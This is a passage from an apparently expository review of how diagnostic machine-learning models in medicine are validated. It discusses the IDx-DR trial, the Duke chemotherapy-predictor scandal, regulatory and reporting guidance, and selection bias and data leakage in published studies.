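However, an archive can hold ten dated models as easily as one, so this is a reason to end the search before the study, but not to narrow it to one model. A lock also does not prove that a study was the developers' first attempt. A company could lock a model, see it fail in a study, lock another and report only the second study. Outsiders can detect this if companies register every study before it begins.

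### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* lists IDx-DR under its present name, LumineticsCore. The system analyses two photographs of each eye. Its neural networks and other detectors check for signs such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. A positive result means that the patient has swelling at the centre of the retina or more than mild retinopathy, and should see a specialist.

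Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. None of them had an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software and its cut-off before it began. This firm also held the images and results in escrow and did all maintenance, so IDx had no access to the system until the data were final.

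Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs and scans of the same patients' retinas for the reference standard. Three expert readers graded these photographs by majority vote without seeing the system's results.

Measuring sensitivity required enough patients with the disease, so partway through, the trial began targeting recruitment at people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The statistician who made this change had access to neither the system's results nor the reference results. Both results were available for 819 participants, of whom 198 had the disease.

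| | Minimum | Accuracy assumed in planning | Observed | Adjusted estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 173/198 = 87.4% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 556/621 = 89.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The adjusted specificity corrects for the change in recruitment. The system met both endpoints, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA had allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images.

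Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its "superiority endpoints" of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Both estimates were above these figures, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%. They planned to test the results against 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity, and used the higher figures as the accuracies they hoped to find. A Wald test on the observed sensitivity gives Z = 5.2 against 75% but 1.0 against 85%, so the trial confirmed a sensitivity above 75% but not one above 85%. It did confirm a specificity above 82.5%.

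Incomplete results show why the analysis plan matters. Forty participants had no reference result. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%, both still significantly above the minimums. Another 33 participants had a reference result but no result from the system, because it rejected their photographs. Ten of those 33 had the disease.

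Under the system's labelling, doctors should retest or refer such patients. Counting all 33 as positive gives a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 86.3%, while counting them as negative gives 83.2% and 89.9%. Investigators who decided how to count them after seeing the results could pick whichever pair they preferred.

### What fresh patients can and cannot reveal

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a drop, which they attribute to less skilled photographers, recruitment that was less favourable to the system, and a stricter reference standard. In the laboratory, experts judged the same flat photographs that the system analysed. The trial's reference standard used stereoscopic photographs, which can show swelling that a flat image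 misses. Testing on a random split of the laboratory data would not have revealed the effect of any of these differences.

Part of the drop therefore came from a change in the reference standard, which can greatly alter apparent accuracy. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for diabetic retinopathy, describes a Dutch study in which three specialists graded patients' photographs by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one set and 68% under the other. The patients were new to the system in both cases, so using fresh patients could not show which figure was right.

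New patients can also be unrepresentative. In the IDx-DR trial, 500 participants entered through ordinary recruitment, and 19% of them had the disease. The investigators sought out another 319 for their poor blood sugar control, and 32% of those had it. Across both groups, 73% of positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 19%, about 67% would have been. Westphal and colleagues list other sources of bias that independent test data does not remove, such as skipping some eligible patients or comparing severe cases with healthy people.

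A single trial also shows only the shift between the development data and the trial's setting. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. Only 63% received a classification, because staff could not obtain photographs of 11% and the system rejected the photographs of another 26%. In the American trial, 96% of participants with a reference result had received a classification.

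The two studies differed in more than their software. The American staff could retake rejected photographs and use drops to widen the pupils, which 24% of participants needed. Hunfeld and colleagues allowed neither, because they wanted to examine screening without medical intervention. Half of their patients had type 1 diabetes, compared with 7% in the trial. The trial's accuracy figures therefore apply to a system used with retakes and eye drops, on patients like those the trial enrolled.

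### The Duke University predictors

In 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. From a standard panel of cancer cells grown in the laboratory, they picked those most sensitive and most resistant to a drug. They then found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups and used them to build a model that classified patients as likely or unlikely to respond. Although these models predicted response to treatment, they needed the same kind of assessment as diagnostic models.

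The Duke team reported good results on independent samples for several drugs. From 2007, three trials at Duke used such models to choose chemotherapy for patients with lung or breast cancer, and had enrolled 127 people by July 2010.

Baggerly and Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the results for colleagues who wanted to use the method. The Duke team had tested its model for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukaemia samples and reported that 23 were sensitive and 99 resistant. But the study that supplied the samples had recorded 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant, which suggested that someone had reversed the labels. With reversed labels, doctors using a model that seemed accurate would give the drug to the patients least likely to benefit.

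The samples in the posted data had no names, so Baggerly and Coombes compared the samples' gene measurements pair by pair. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One appeared four times, labeled "sensitive" once and "resistant" three times.

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), written at the request of the National Cancer Institute, describes further problems. The Duke researchers had not locked the models before evaluating them. They used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours without explaining how they chose them, and did not report whether they knew the patients' outcomes when they calculated the predictions. Baggerly and Coombes also objected that the team had combined training and test samples during development, but Potti and Nevins rejected this. The published evidence for the cisplatin model came from ovarian cancer, but the first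 trial used the model to treat people with lung cancer.

Locking the models would not have been enough, because some of the test data were false. In one data set of 133 breast cancer patients, 34 had responded to treatment and 99 had not. The Duke version had the same totals but gave the wrong outcome for 24 patients, 12 in each direction, so checking the totals would not have revealed the errors. The model appeared to work only when tested against the false outcomes. The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the test patients' diagnoses or outcomes are correct.

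Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly sent the university a report that all the samples in a newly posted validation set had the wrong labels. Duke's leaders did not give it to the reviewers because they feared it would "bias" the review. The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate it, and the trials resumed. Duke suspended them again in July 2010 and ended them by February 2011.

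The researchers retracted the 2006 paper and several others. Salter, Acharya and colleagues (2011) state in one of the notices, *Retraction*, that in two instances the models did not predict patients' responses once the labels were corrected.

The National Cancer Institute had been more cautious with another Duke model, a score for lung cancer. At its insistence, a trial of the score kept the results hidden and did not use them to choose treatment. When the institute later obtained the data and code, it found the model unstable and could not reproduce the earlier results.

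The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers lock every step of the computation before a test leaves the discovery phase. They should then confirm the test on independent samples, where feasible without access to the patients' outcomes until they have applied the locked model. The Institute also recommended that researchers share their data and code, and that they not change a test during a trial without amending the protocol and consulting the FDA. A substantial change might mean starting the study again. The recommendations led to a checklist for researchers planning such trials. Hayes (2013), in *OMICS-based personalized oncology*, welcomed the checklist as part of a wider effort to make the field more rigorous.

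### Independent data, a locked model and a single model

The problems at Duke arose from incorrect data and models that changed, not from testing too many locked models. People who recommend the single-model rule often combine three demands: that the test data be independent, that the model be locked, and that only one model be tested. A study can meet any two of these without the third.

If a team locks one model but reports its score on the data used to choose it, the score is inflated because the data are not independent. If the team fixes the model's weights but chooses the cut-off on fresh patients, the patients are independent but the model was not locked. If the team locks ten models and tests them all on fresh patients, the models are locked and the data are independent, but the best of the ten scores is still too high on average, and ordinary tests at the 5% level raise the risk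 of a false claim, as calculated earlier.

The ten-model study can still control its errors by testing each model at 0.5%. The chance of any false claim is then at most 5%, however closely the models' errors are related. The proof by conditioning on D still works because the development data determine all ten models and therefore all the hypotheses. Westphal and Brannath accordingly allow several models, provided that the investigators don't change them after seeing the test data.

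They also point out that the single-model rule can be described as a test of every candidate the developers trained. The developers reserve the entire 5% for the model they choose and treat all the others as failures without testing them.

When only one model is tested, its score needs no correction, the ordinary hypothesis test is valid in large samples, and the model doesn't have to meet the stricter threshold that testing several would require. There can also be an ethical reason to test only one. Westphal and colleagues note that when each diagnostic test needs its own biological sample, investigators often cannot justify subjecting patients to more than one new test. This reason doesn't apply when all the models analyse the same retinal photograph, since the patient undergoes nothing extra.

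Westphal and colleagues consider it reasonable to evaluate a single model when the development data are plentiful and representative of the intended patients. They cite IDx-DR as a good example of a thorough evaluation. Its developers had refined its algorithms for almost two decades and trained its detectors on more than a million image patches. Developers with 50 diseased patients in their validation data have much less reason to be confident in their choice of model.

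## What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The EU's AI Act and the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices both call for independent test data, but neither limits developers to testing one model. The FDA also recommends that developers not change the model once they have seen the test results. The guidelines that medical journals and reviewers use allow for studies of several models. Testing only one model is a custom, and how far a developer may depart from it depends on which documents are binding and what they leave unspecified.

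### Which documents are binding

A company that breaks a law can lose the right to sell its product. Guidance describes the evidence a regulator would like to see, but a company may persuade the regulator by other means. Reporting guidelines have no legal force, although a journal can refuse a paper that ignores them.

American law requires manufacturers to validate a device's design, which includes testing it under actual or simulated conditions of use. Since February 2026 this duty has come mainly from ISO 13485, an international quality standard that the FDA considers substantially similar to its older rules. The duty applies to medical devices generally and is not specific to machine learning. When the FDA authorises a new type of device, it can also set special controls that later devices of the same type must meet.

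The detailed American advice on AI is in the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. Even a final version would not be binding, because the FDA uses "should" in its guidance for recommendations, not requirements. Finishing the document was a second-tier priority in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The agency has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), so it was still a draft at the start of October 2026.

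National regulators coordinate their approaches through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The ten principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) derive from a list by the American, Canadian and British regulators, published in Britain as MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). IMDRF offers them as "a call to action" to standards bodies and regulators, so they don't bind companies. A longer draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), says it is neither regulation nor guidance.

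The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes a diagnostic model as high-risk if the model is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. As adopted, the Act applies its requirements for such devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028. In December 2026 these requirements did not yet apply, but the EU's medical device regulations already required clinical evidence that a device performs as intended.

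The European Medicines Agency's guideline *Clinical evaluation of diagnostic agents* covers agents that doctors administer to patients, such as injected substances that make organs visible on a scan, but not software that reads the scan. The agency is revising the guideline and its appendix on imaging agents, and the European Association of Nuclear Medicine has commented on the plan in *Submission of comments on Concept paper on the revision of the Guideline* (2026). Investigators can borrow ideas from the guideline, but it doesn't impose duties on the developers of a diagnostic model.

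### Independent test data

The FDA gives the most detailed advice on independence. It says a company should explain how it kept the test data away from the developers, and that the data should generally come from hospitals that did not contribute to development. At least three American sites in different regions may be appropriate. Developers may remove incomplete or incorrect records from their training data, but they should process test data only as it would be processed in real use, because otherwise the test would be easier than the device's actual work.

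IMDRF's fourth principle is that training and test sets should be independent, but it doesn't mention data used for tuning or choosing a model. Developers could therefore run 20 models on their test data, report only the inflated highest score, and claim to have followed the principle's wording. It would be harder to argue that this fits its purpose, since developers are also expected to address all potential sources of dependence.

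The FDA counts training, tuning and the evaluation of tuned models as "development", and asks for test data separate from all of it. The newer IMDRF draft is less consistent. In one passage it recommends test data separate from the training data, and in another it recommends test data independent of everything used to develop the model.

The AI Act defines training, validation and testing data separately. Developers use training data to fit a system's parameters, and validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings. The validation data may be part of the training set. Testing data provide an independent evaluation to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on sale. The Act uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, whereas the FDA and IMDRF use it in the medical sense.

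Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, requires the training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It applies to each set "whenever such data sets are used", so it doesn't require developers to split their data three ways. Only the Act's definition of testing data requires the test data to be independent, and it doesn't specify whether the test patients must come from different hospitals.

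### A model that stays fixed

The FDA in effect recommends testing a locked model. It advises companies to finish the protocol and analysis plan before the study starts, to record which software version processed each patient's data, and not to adjust the model "opportunistically in light of the test data". It also advises them to justify any repeated tests, which makes it harder to lock and test one model after another until one passes.

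The advice allows some changes after the test. If the released version differs from the tested one, the company should list the differences and assess their effect on safety and effectiveness. A model refitted on additional patients would need such an assessment. The FDA objects to adjustments made without its agreement, so a company may be able to negotiate a change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned updates to models already on the market.

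IMDRF's ten principles don't mention locking the model. IMDRF comes closer in its 2026 draft, where it recommends assessing the "finalized" model and choosing the acceptance criteria and statistical methods at the planning stage. Under the AI Act, companies must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, and keep dated and signed test reports. These duties fix the standard the model must meet and create a record, but they don't expressly forbid changing the model between tests.

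### The number of models

In its advice on data, model development and validation, the FDA sets no limit on the number of candidate models in a study. It recommends that the analysis plan include methods for "handling multiplicity issues" and controlling the overall rate of false claims, typically at 2.5% for one-sided tests. This advice would cover competing models, but it is not evidence that the FDA had them in mind, because several endpoints or subgroups also create multiplicity.

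The FDA expressly allows devices with more than one cut-off. A company can let users choose among "pre-defined operating points", and should then describe how it selected those points and how the device performs at them. The evaluation of such a device includes several candidates, one for each cut-off.

The FDA also uses "model" for a component of a single device, which can cause confusion here. A product that uses one network to locate the lungs on an X-ray and another to detect disease in them contains two models, but it is one candidate because it produces one result for each patient. Permission to build a device from several models therefore does not allow a developer to test several rival devices.

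The FDA also asks how a company trained the model, which settings it used, how it set any thresholds and how the model scored during tuning. It doesn't ask how many candidate models the company discarded, but that number doesn't bias the final performance estimate if the test data are independent.

Neither IMDRF document limits the number of models, nor does the AI Act. The single-model rule comes from the customary advice to developers, which the IDx-DR trial followed. There is still some reason to follow this advice, because the FDA does not promise to accept a study of several candidates and may ask for whatever further information a device seems to need. It encourages companies that plan to use new validation methods to discuss them with the agency early.

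### Reporting guidelines and the appraisal of studies

TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, including diagnostic ones. It asks researchers to report whether and how they divided their data (item 12a), and how many participants and outcome events went into each stage (item 21). It also asks them to describe every step in building the model, including tuning and internal validation (item 12c). Internal validation includes methods such as cross-validation and the bootstrap, so a correction for optimism belongs under this item. Researchers who compared several models are also asked to name the measures they used (item 12e).

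No TRIPOD+AI item requires authors to report the number of candidate models, although a full description of how the model was built should reveal it. Authors can also follow every item and still publish an inflated score from a bad design, for example by running 20 models on the test data, keeping the best, and reporting that they did so.

STARD-AI (Sounderajah and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and adds or changes 18 items in an older checklist, STARD 2015. The new material covers the data sets, the AI system, its evaluation, and fairness, so this part of a report should explain how the investigators kept test patients separate from those used in development. Two requests from the older checklist bear on locking and on the number of models. Investigators should distinguish cut-offs they specified in advance from exploratory ones, and should describe their methods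 for estimating or comparing accuracy. The reference to comparing accuracy implies that a study can include more than one test.

PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging studies, intended mainly for systematic reviewers. Moons, Damen and colleagues published it in 2025 to replace PROBAST, a 2019 tool that the FDA cites when it warns about leakage. Appraisers answer 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. The questions fall into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

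Suppose researchers choose the best of 20 models on their test data and report that model's score without correction. An appraiser should rate the analysis at high risk of bias, because the researchers used the same patients to choose the model and to estimate its accuracy. That rating alone puts the whole evaluation at high risk, even if the patients, measurements and diagnoses are all in order. The rating could be better if the researchers had tested the chosen model again on other patients, or had repeated the selection inside each round of cross-validation. If the paper doesn't explain how they chose the model, the appraiser doesn't have enough information to rate the analysis at low risk.

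| Document | Status | Independent test data | Model fixed before testing | Limit of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, but the high-risk rules did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026 | Yes, by definition | Not stated | None |
| FDA draft | Non-binding, still a draft in October 2026 | Recommended, and separate from tuning data too | Recommended | None; plan for multiple tests |
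| IMDRF principles | Non-binding | Recommended | Not stated | None |
| IMDRF draft framework | Non-binding | Recommended | Implied by "finalized" | None |
| TRIPOD+AI | Publication norm | Report how the data were divided | Report any later updating | None; report comparisons |
| STARD-AI | Publication norm | Report the data sets | Report which cut-offs were pre-specified | None; report comparisons |
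| PROBAST+AI | Appraisal tool | Affects the risk of bias | Affects the risk of bias | None |

### A submission with five models

A hypothetical company has five locked models that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It recruits 1,000 new patients, 200 of whom have the disease, at four American hospitals that took no part in development. All five models analyse every patient's X-ray. The FDA recommends this design for comparing a device with a clinician or another device, because neither then gets the easier cases. In this example, a model succeeds if its sensitivity exceeds 85% and its specificity exceeds 80%.

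If the developers had no access to the test data, the study meets the independence requirement in every document. To follow the FDA's advice on locking, the company archives the five models with their cut-offs and names them all in its analysis plan. It also has to plan for multiplicity, so it divides the 2.5% risk of a false claim equally and tests each model at 0.5%. A model then needs a Z above 2.58 on both endpoints, instead of 1.96.

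Suppose that all five models pass easily on specificity. The best model detects 182 of the 200 patients with tuberculosis, a sensitivity of 91%, which gives Z = 2.96. The runner-up detects 180, which gives Z = 2.36. The best model passes and the runner-up fails, although it would have passed if the company had tested it alone. The company can claim that its best model's sensitivity exceeds 85%, since the lower confidence limit, calculated at the stricter level, is 85.8%. It has less support for the 91% figure, which is probably too high because it is the highest of five scores.

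Rejected images could make the comparison unfair. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps for detecting skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, except that one rejects more photographs as low-quality. That app appears more accurate because many of the photographs it rejects are hard to diagnose rather than low-quality. The FDA recommends checking the proportion of rejected cases and recalculating accuracy as if the device had got them all wrong. The tuberculosis company should do this for each of its five models.

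The company may also be tempted to improve its product after seeing the results. If it sold a product that averaged the five models' scores, it would be selling a sixth model that was not in the plan. Moving the winning model's cut-off would also create a new candidate. The FDA warns against this kind of adjustment.

Under the AI Act, the more natural reading is that testing data remain testing data even when the company uses them to pick the best of five models. The Act's definition of validation data mentions tuning a system's settings and its learning process, and the company had finished both before the study. The Act also has no rule on multiple comparisons, so a company that tested all five models at 2.5% would not break any explicit provision.

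In a journal article that followed TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI, the company would describe all five models and how it compared them. An appraiser using PROBAST+AI could then check the correction. If the article mentioned only the best-scoring model, readers would think the study had tested only one locked model, and could not know that 91% was the best of five scores.

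## How well published studies keep selection and evaluation apart

Researchers often choose a model based partly on data from the same patients they use for its final score, even when they have set some patients aside. This mistake is hard to spot in a published paper because it depends on the order of the researchers' steps. The clearest evidence of its size comes from people who repeated the work in the right order.

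### Choosing genes before cross-validation

Around 2000, several groups reported that they could classify tissue samples almost without error from the activity of two or three genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two of the data sets behind these reports. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples (40 tumours and 22 normal). The other covered 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia.

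One group picked three genes using all the samples, and only then split the samples at random into training and test sets. Over 200 such splits, the test error averaged 10.7% for colon tissue and zero for leukaemia, but every test sample had already been used to pick the genes.

The same leak affects cross-validation if researchers pick the genes before splitting the samples. With three genes picked this way from the colon data, a simple classifier had a cross-validated error of 6.5%. When Ambroise and McLachlan picked the genes again in every round, using only that round's training samples, the error was about 15% with eight or more genes. For leukaemia, the same correction raised the error from zero to about 5%.

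They also checked the corrected cross-validation against held-out samples. They split the colon samples in half 50 times, picked genes and fitted a support vector machine on one half, and tested it on the other. The average test error was never below 17.5%, however many genes they kept, and the corrected cross-validation gave a similar estimate.

Finally, they shuffled the colon diagnoses 20 times to remove any real signal, as Boulesteix and Strobl did later. The uncorrected error was still close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The corrected error was between 40% and 45%.

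*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques*, published in 2006, cites nine papers whose results still carried this bias despite the warning. It also describes a milder error, in which researchers use the training data to produce a series of candidate gene sets, choose the set that scores best on the validation data, and report that same score. This error is ordinary selection-induced optimism, and it is still common.

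### Nominating models before seeing the outside data

The MAQC Consortium (2010), a collaboration of the FDA, other agencies, companies and universities, ran the largest test of ordinary practice, *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices*. The consortium gave six sets of gene measurements to 36 teams, which built more than 30,000 models to predict up to 13 outcomes, such as liver damage in rats, the oestrogen-receptor status of breast cancers and survival in neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Four outcomes were disguised controls. Two were the patients' sex, which is easy to predict from gene activity, and two were random labels, which nobody can predict.

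Each team froze its models and nominated one for every outcome it had analysed. The consortium then picked one nominee per outcome before testing the models on samples the teams had never seen. It therefore followed the single-model rule for its 13 picks, but also learned how the other models performed.

The consortium scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. Among 18,060 models with complete records, cross-validation scores and scores on the unseen samples had a correlation of 0.84. For the 13 selected models, the correlation was 0.95. Even so, the selected models scored lower on the unseen samples than in cross-validation for most outcomes.

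Internal scores can be inflated and still correlate highly with external scores, because adding 0.1 to every internal score would leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation is also high largely because some outcomes were much easier to predict than others. The average external score was above 0.7 for the patients' sex and about zero for the random labels, and the choice of outcome explained more than 65% of the variation in external scores. The correlation is therefore good evidence that cross-validation can tell an easy problem from a hard one, but weaker evidence that it can find the best of several models for the same problem.

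The consortium attributes the closer agreement among its 13 picks to expert review of the teams' plans. But with only 13 pairs of scores, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.84 to 0.99, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Results also depended on the teams' skill. Among the 17 teams that analysed everything, the average external score on the 11 real outcomes ranged from 0.26 to 0.53. Some teams' internal scores were far too high, and the consortium traced several of these cases to biased gene selection and cross-validation, eight years after Ambroise and McLachlan's paper. It also found errors in the data. Nearly all the models predicted a sex that differed from the record for eight neuroblastoma patients, and when the researchers checked, the records were wrong for three of them.

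### How many studies use outside data

Kim and colleagues (2019) reviewed 516 studies of AI for medical images published in 2018 and found that only 31 of them, or 6%, included external validation, which tests a model on outside patients. This has improved since, but unevenly. Arun and colleagues (2025) searched almost 15 years of publications for external validations of AI that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope slides and found 22 studies, many of which used small or unrepresentative sets of patients.

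Accuracy usually falls when researchers test models on outside data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in the review mentioned earlier, compared internal and external results for 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology. Of these, 70 (81%) scored lower on outside data, and 42 lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without selection, leakage or distribution shift, chance would have lowered about half of the scores. The real falls may be larger than the published ones, because researchers whose models fail elsewhere have less reason to publish.

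The many diagnostic models built during the COVID-19 pandemic received some of the harshest reviews. Roberts and colleagues (2021) found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020 on machine learning for chest X-rays and CT scans of COVID-19 patients. Only 62 passed their screening for relevance and quality, and they judged that none of the models in those 62 had potential clinical use. Some developers had taken their images of non-COVID pneumonia from a dataset of children aged one to five, and a model trained on such data may learn to tell adults from children. In a *BMJ* review that at one stage covered 75 diagnostic models using medical images, Wynants and colleagues rated almost all the models they examined at high or unclear risk of bias.

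Leakage also occurs outside medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of it from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They gathered errors that other researchers had already found, so their count doesn't measure what share of all papers is affected. They also re-analysed several studies that predicted civil wars. Once they removed the leakage, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

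### Claims to outperform other models

A paper can keep its test data separate and still claim too much for its winning model. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of papers introducing a new method claimed that it outperformed others. Most relied on average scores alone. The researchers estimated the probability that each claimed ranking was due to chance. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of papers on segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image.

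These figures mean that the evidence for most of the claims was weaker than the usual statistical standard, not that 86% of them were false. The calculation depends on how often two models agree about the same image. Papers seldom report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data.

The strength of the evidence that a new model is better than an older one depends partly on how often the two agree. Suppose the new model classifies 180 of 200 images correctly and the older one 176. If they disagree on 20 images, the new model is right on 12 of these and the old one on eight. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large in the new one's favour 25% of the time. If they disagree on only four images and the new model is right on all of them, the figure is 6%. Because the scores are the same in both cases, readers cannot judge from them alone whether the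 new model is better.

### Four papers from 2026

Studies now routinely compare many algorithms, and papers from 2026 differ in how they let the comparison affect the final score. In *Integrating phase-rectified signal averaging with machine learning to predict stroke-associated infections*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify stroke patients who develop an infection in hospital. They had 392 patients, 56 of them infected, and put 30% in a test set. They tuned and locked every model on the training patients, then compared all ten on the test set. They chose CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, partly because it had the highest test AUC, 0.939, and so used their test data as validation data.

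The resulting optimism is probably small. The reported 95% interval of 0.894 to 0.984 implies a standard error of about 0.023, and three competing models scored between 0.916 and 0.919. If all four models were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the bias formula gives an expected optimism of about 0.012.

The small number of infected patients matters more. The sensitivities in the paper are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which implies that the test set had 16 infected patients. CatBoost detected 14 of them, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 62% to 98%. Four other models detected all 16, but their specificities were 69% to 76%, compared with 92% for CatBoost. This difference may be due as much to the cut-offs as to the models themselves. The study is reasonable evidence that models of this kind can separate infected from uninfected patients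 at one hospital, but it cannot show that CatBoost is the best of them or how CatBoost would perform elsewhere.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Oral and gut microbiota dysbiosis with strengthened oral–gut connectivity*, planned a stricter separation. They used bacteria from the mouth and gut to identify cognitive impairment in 133 stroke patients, and reserved the test set for the final evaluation. They selected the bacteria, tuned the models and compared the algorithms on training patients only. With mouth and gut data combined, a neural network had the highest training AUC, 0.979. But their abstract reports 0.945 for XGBoost, the algorithm with the highest AUC on the test set.

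That score is the best of six for the combined data, or the best of 18 counting the models that used mouth or gut data alone. The test set had only about 39 patients, and the 95% interval runs from 0.863 to 0.995. To get an unbiased figure from the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues could have committed to the neural network and reported its test score, whatever it was. They did something close to this for the gut data, giving detailed results for the model that led in training although logistic regression had a higher test AUC. They fairly describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

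In *Enhancing colorectal cancer diagnosis with the ferroptosis marker GPX4 and serum biomarkers*, Mei, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared nine algorithms that combine four blood measurements, using 120 patients with colorectal cancer and 120 healthy people. It is unclear whether they chose the algorithm before or after splitting these people into training and test sets. According to the results section, they made this split "following model selection". If so, they may have used data from the 60 test patients to choose the algorithm. The methods section implies that they split the data first and did all the tuning on the training set.

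Mei and colleagues published the test AUCs of all nine algorithms, which range from 0.833 to 0.911 and average 0.877. Choosing the highest-scoring algorithm does not inflate this average. The protein GPX4, one of the four measurements, had an AUC of 0.873 by itself in the full group of 240. LightGBM, the highest-scoring algorithm, classified 54 of the 60 test patients correctly, four more than ordinary logistic regression.

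Changing the order of the steps would not fix the problem with the choice of participants. The cancer patients were nine years older on average than the healthy group, and 54 of the 101 patients with a recorded stage had stage III or IV disease. The test score therefore does not measure how well the model would find early cancer among people whom doctors suspect of having it.

Only the paper with the most candidate models has outside data. In *Integrating multi-omics and machine learning to decipher the molecular pathways*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 models that distinguish bladder tumours from normal tissue by the activity of four genes. They trained the models on two large public collections, TCGA and GTEx, and ranked them by AUC in an outside cohort, GSE13507. The outside AUCs generally ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. They highlight a model with an AUC of 0.996 on the training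 data and 0.739 in the outside cohort, which they considered the best balance. They evidently did not choose this model for its outside score, which is near the bottom of the range, so selection among the 28 models is unlikely to have inflated that score.

Leakage may have inflated this result, however. Wang and colleagues state that they selected genes only within the training data, but they also describe picking the four genes by running the three algorithms on the tumour and normal samples in GSE13507, the outside cohort. The diagnoses in that cohort therefore influenced which genes the models used.

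Even with this advantage, the highlighted model scored only 0.739 in GSE13507, while one of its genes, ENO1, had an AUC of 0.868 there by itself. Two of its other genes were more active in tumours in GSE13507 but more active in normal tissue in TCGA, so a model trained on TCGA could take their activity as evidence for the wrong class. The model's score suggests that some of what it learned carries over to other samples, but it is not an independent estimate of accuracy, and confirming the ranking of the 28 models would require another cohort.

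### Why accuracy falls

It is tempting to blame the fall from 0.996 to 0.739 on differences between the patients, but several causes are mixed together in it. Let A be the model's true accuracy among patients like those used to develop it, and B its true accuracy among the outside patients. Then

internal score − external score = (internal score − A) + (A − B) + (B − external score).

The first bracket contains selection-induced optimism, leakage and luck, plus overfitting if the internal score comes from the training data, as Wang and colleagues' 0.996 does. The middle bracket is distribution shift. The last is luck alone if the outside patients had no influence on the model. In this example they did, so the external score may be too high, which would make the fall look smaller than it should.

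A study that reports only a model's validation score and its score at a new hospital cannot show how much of the fall came from selection or leakage and how much from distribution shift. Researchers can estimate each part if they also keep an untouched test set from the hospitals that supplied the development data. Suppose a chosen model has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data, 0.86 on the untouched test set and 0.80 at a new hospital. The best estimate is then that 0.04 of the fall came from selection or leakage and 0.06 from distribution shift. Both estimates need many patients. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy people in a set, an AUC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.027, so a gap of 0.04 between two such sets could easily be due to chance.

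An untouched test set will not expose every kind of leakage. For example, if the same patient appears in both the training and the test data, both internal scores will be too high, and the drop in score at a new hospital will look like distribution shift. Researchers who suspect a particular leak can remove it and repeat the analysis on the same patients, as Ambroise and McLachlan did, so that any change in the score cannot be due to different patients. They can also shuffle the diagnoses and rerun every step, including the choice of model. If the final score is clearly better than chance on average over many shuffles, selection or leakage must be responsible. The size of the excess is only a rough guide to the bias in the real analysis, because selection inflates scores less when some candidate models are truly better than others.

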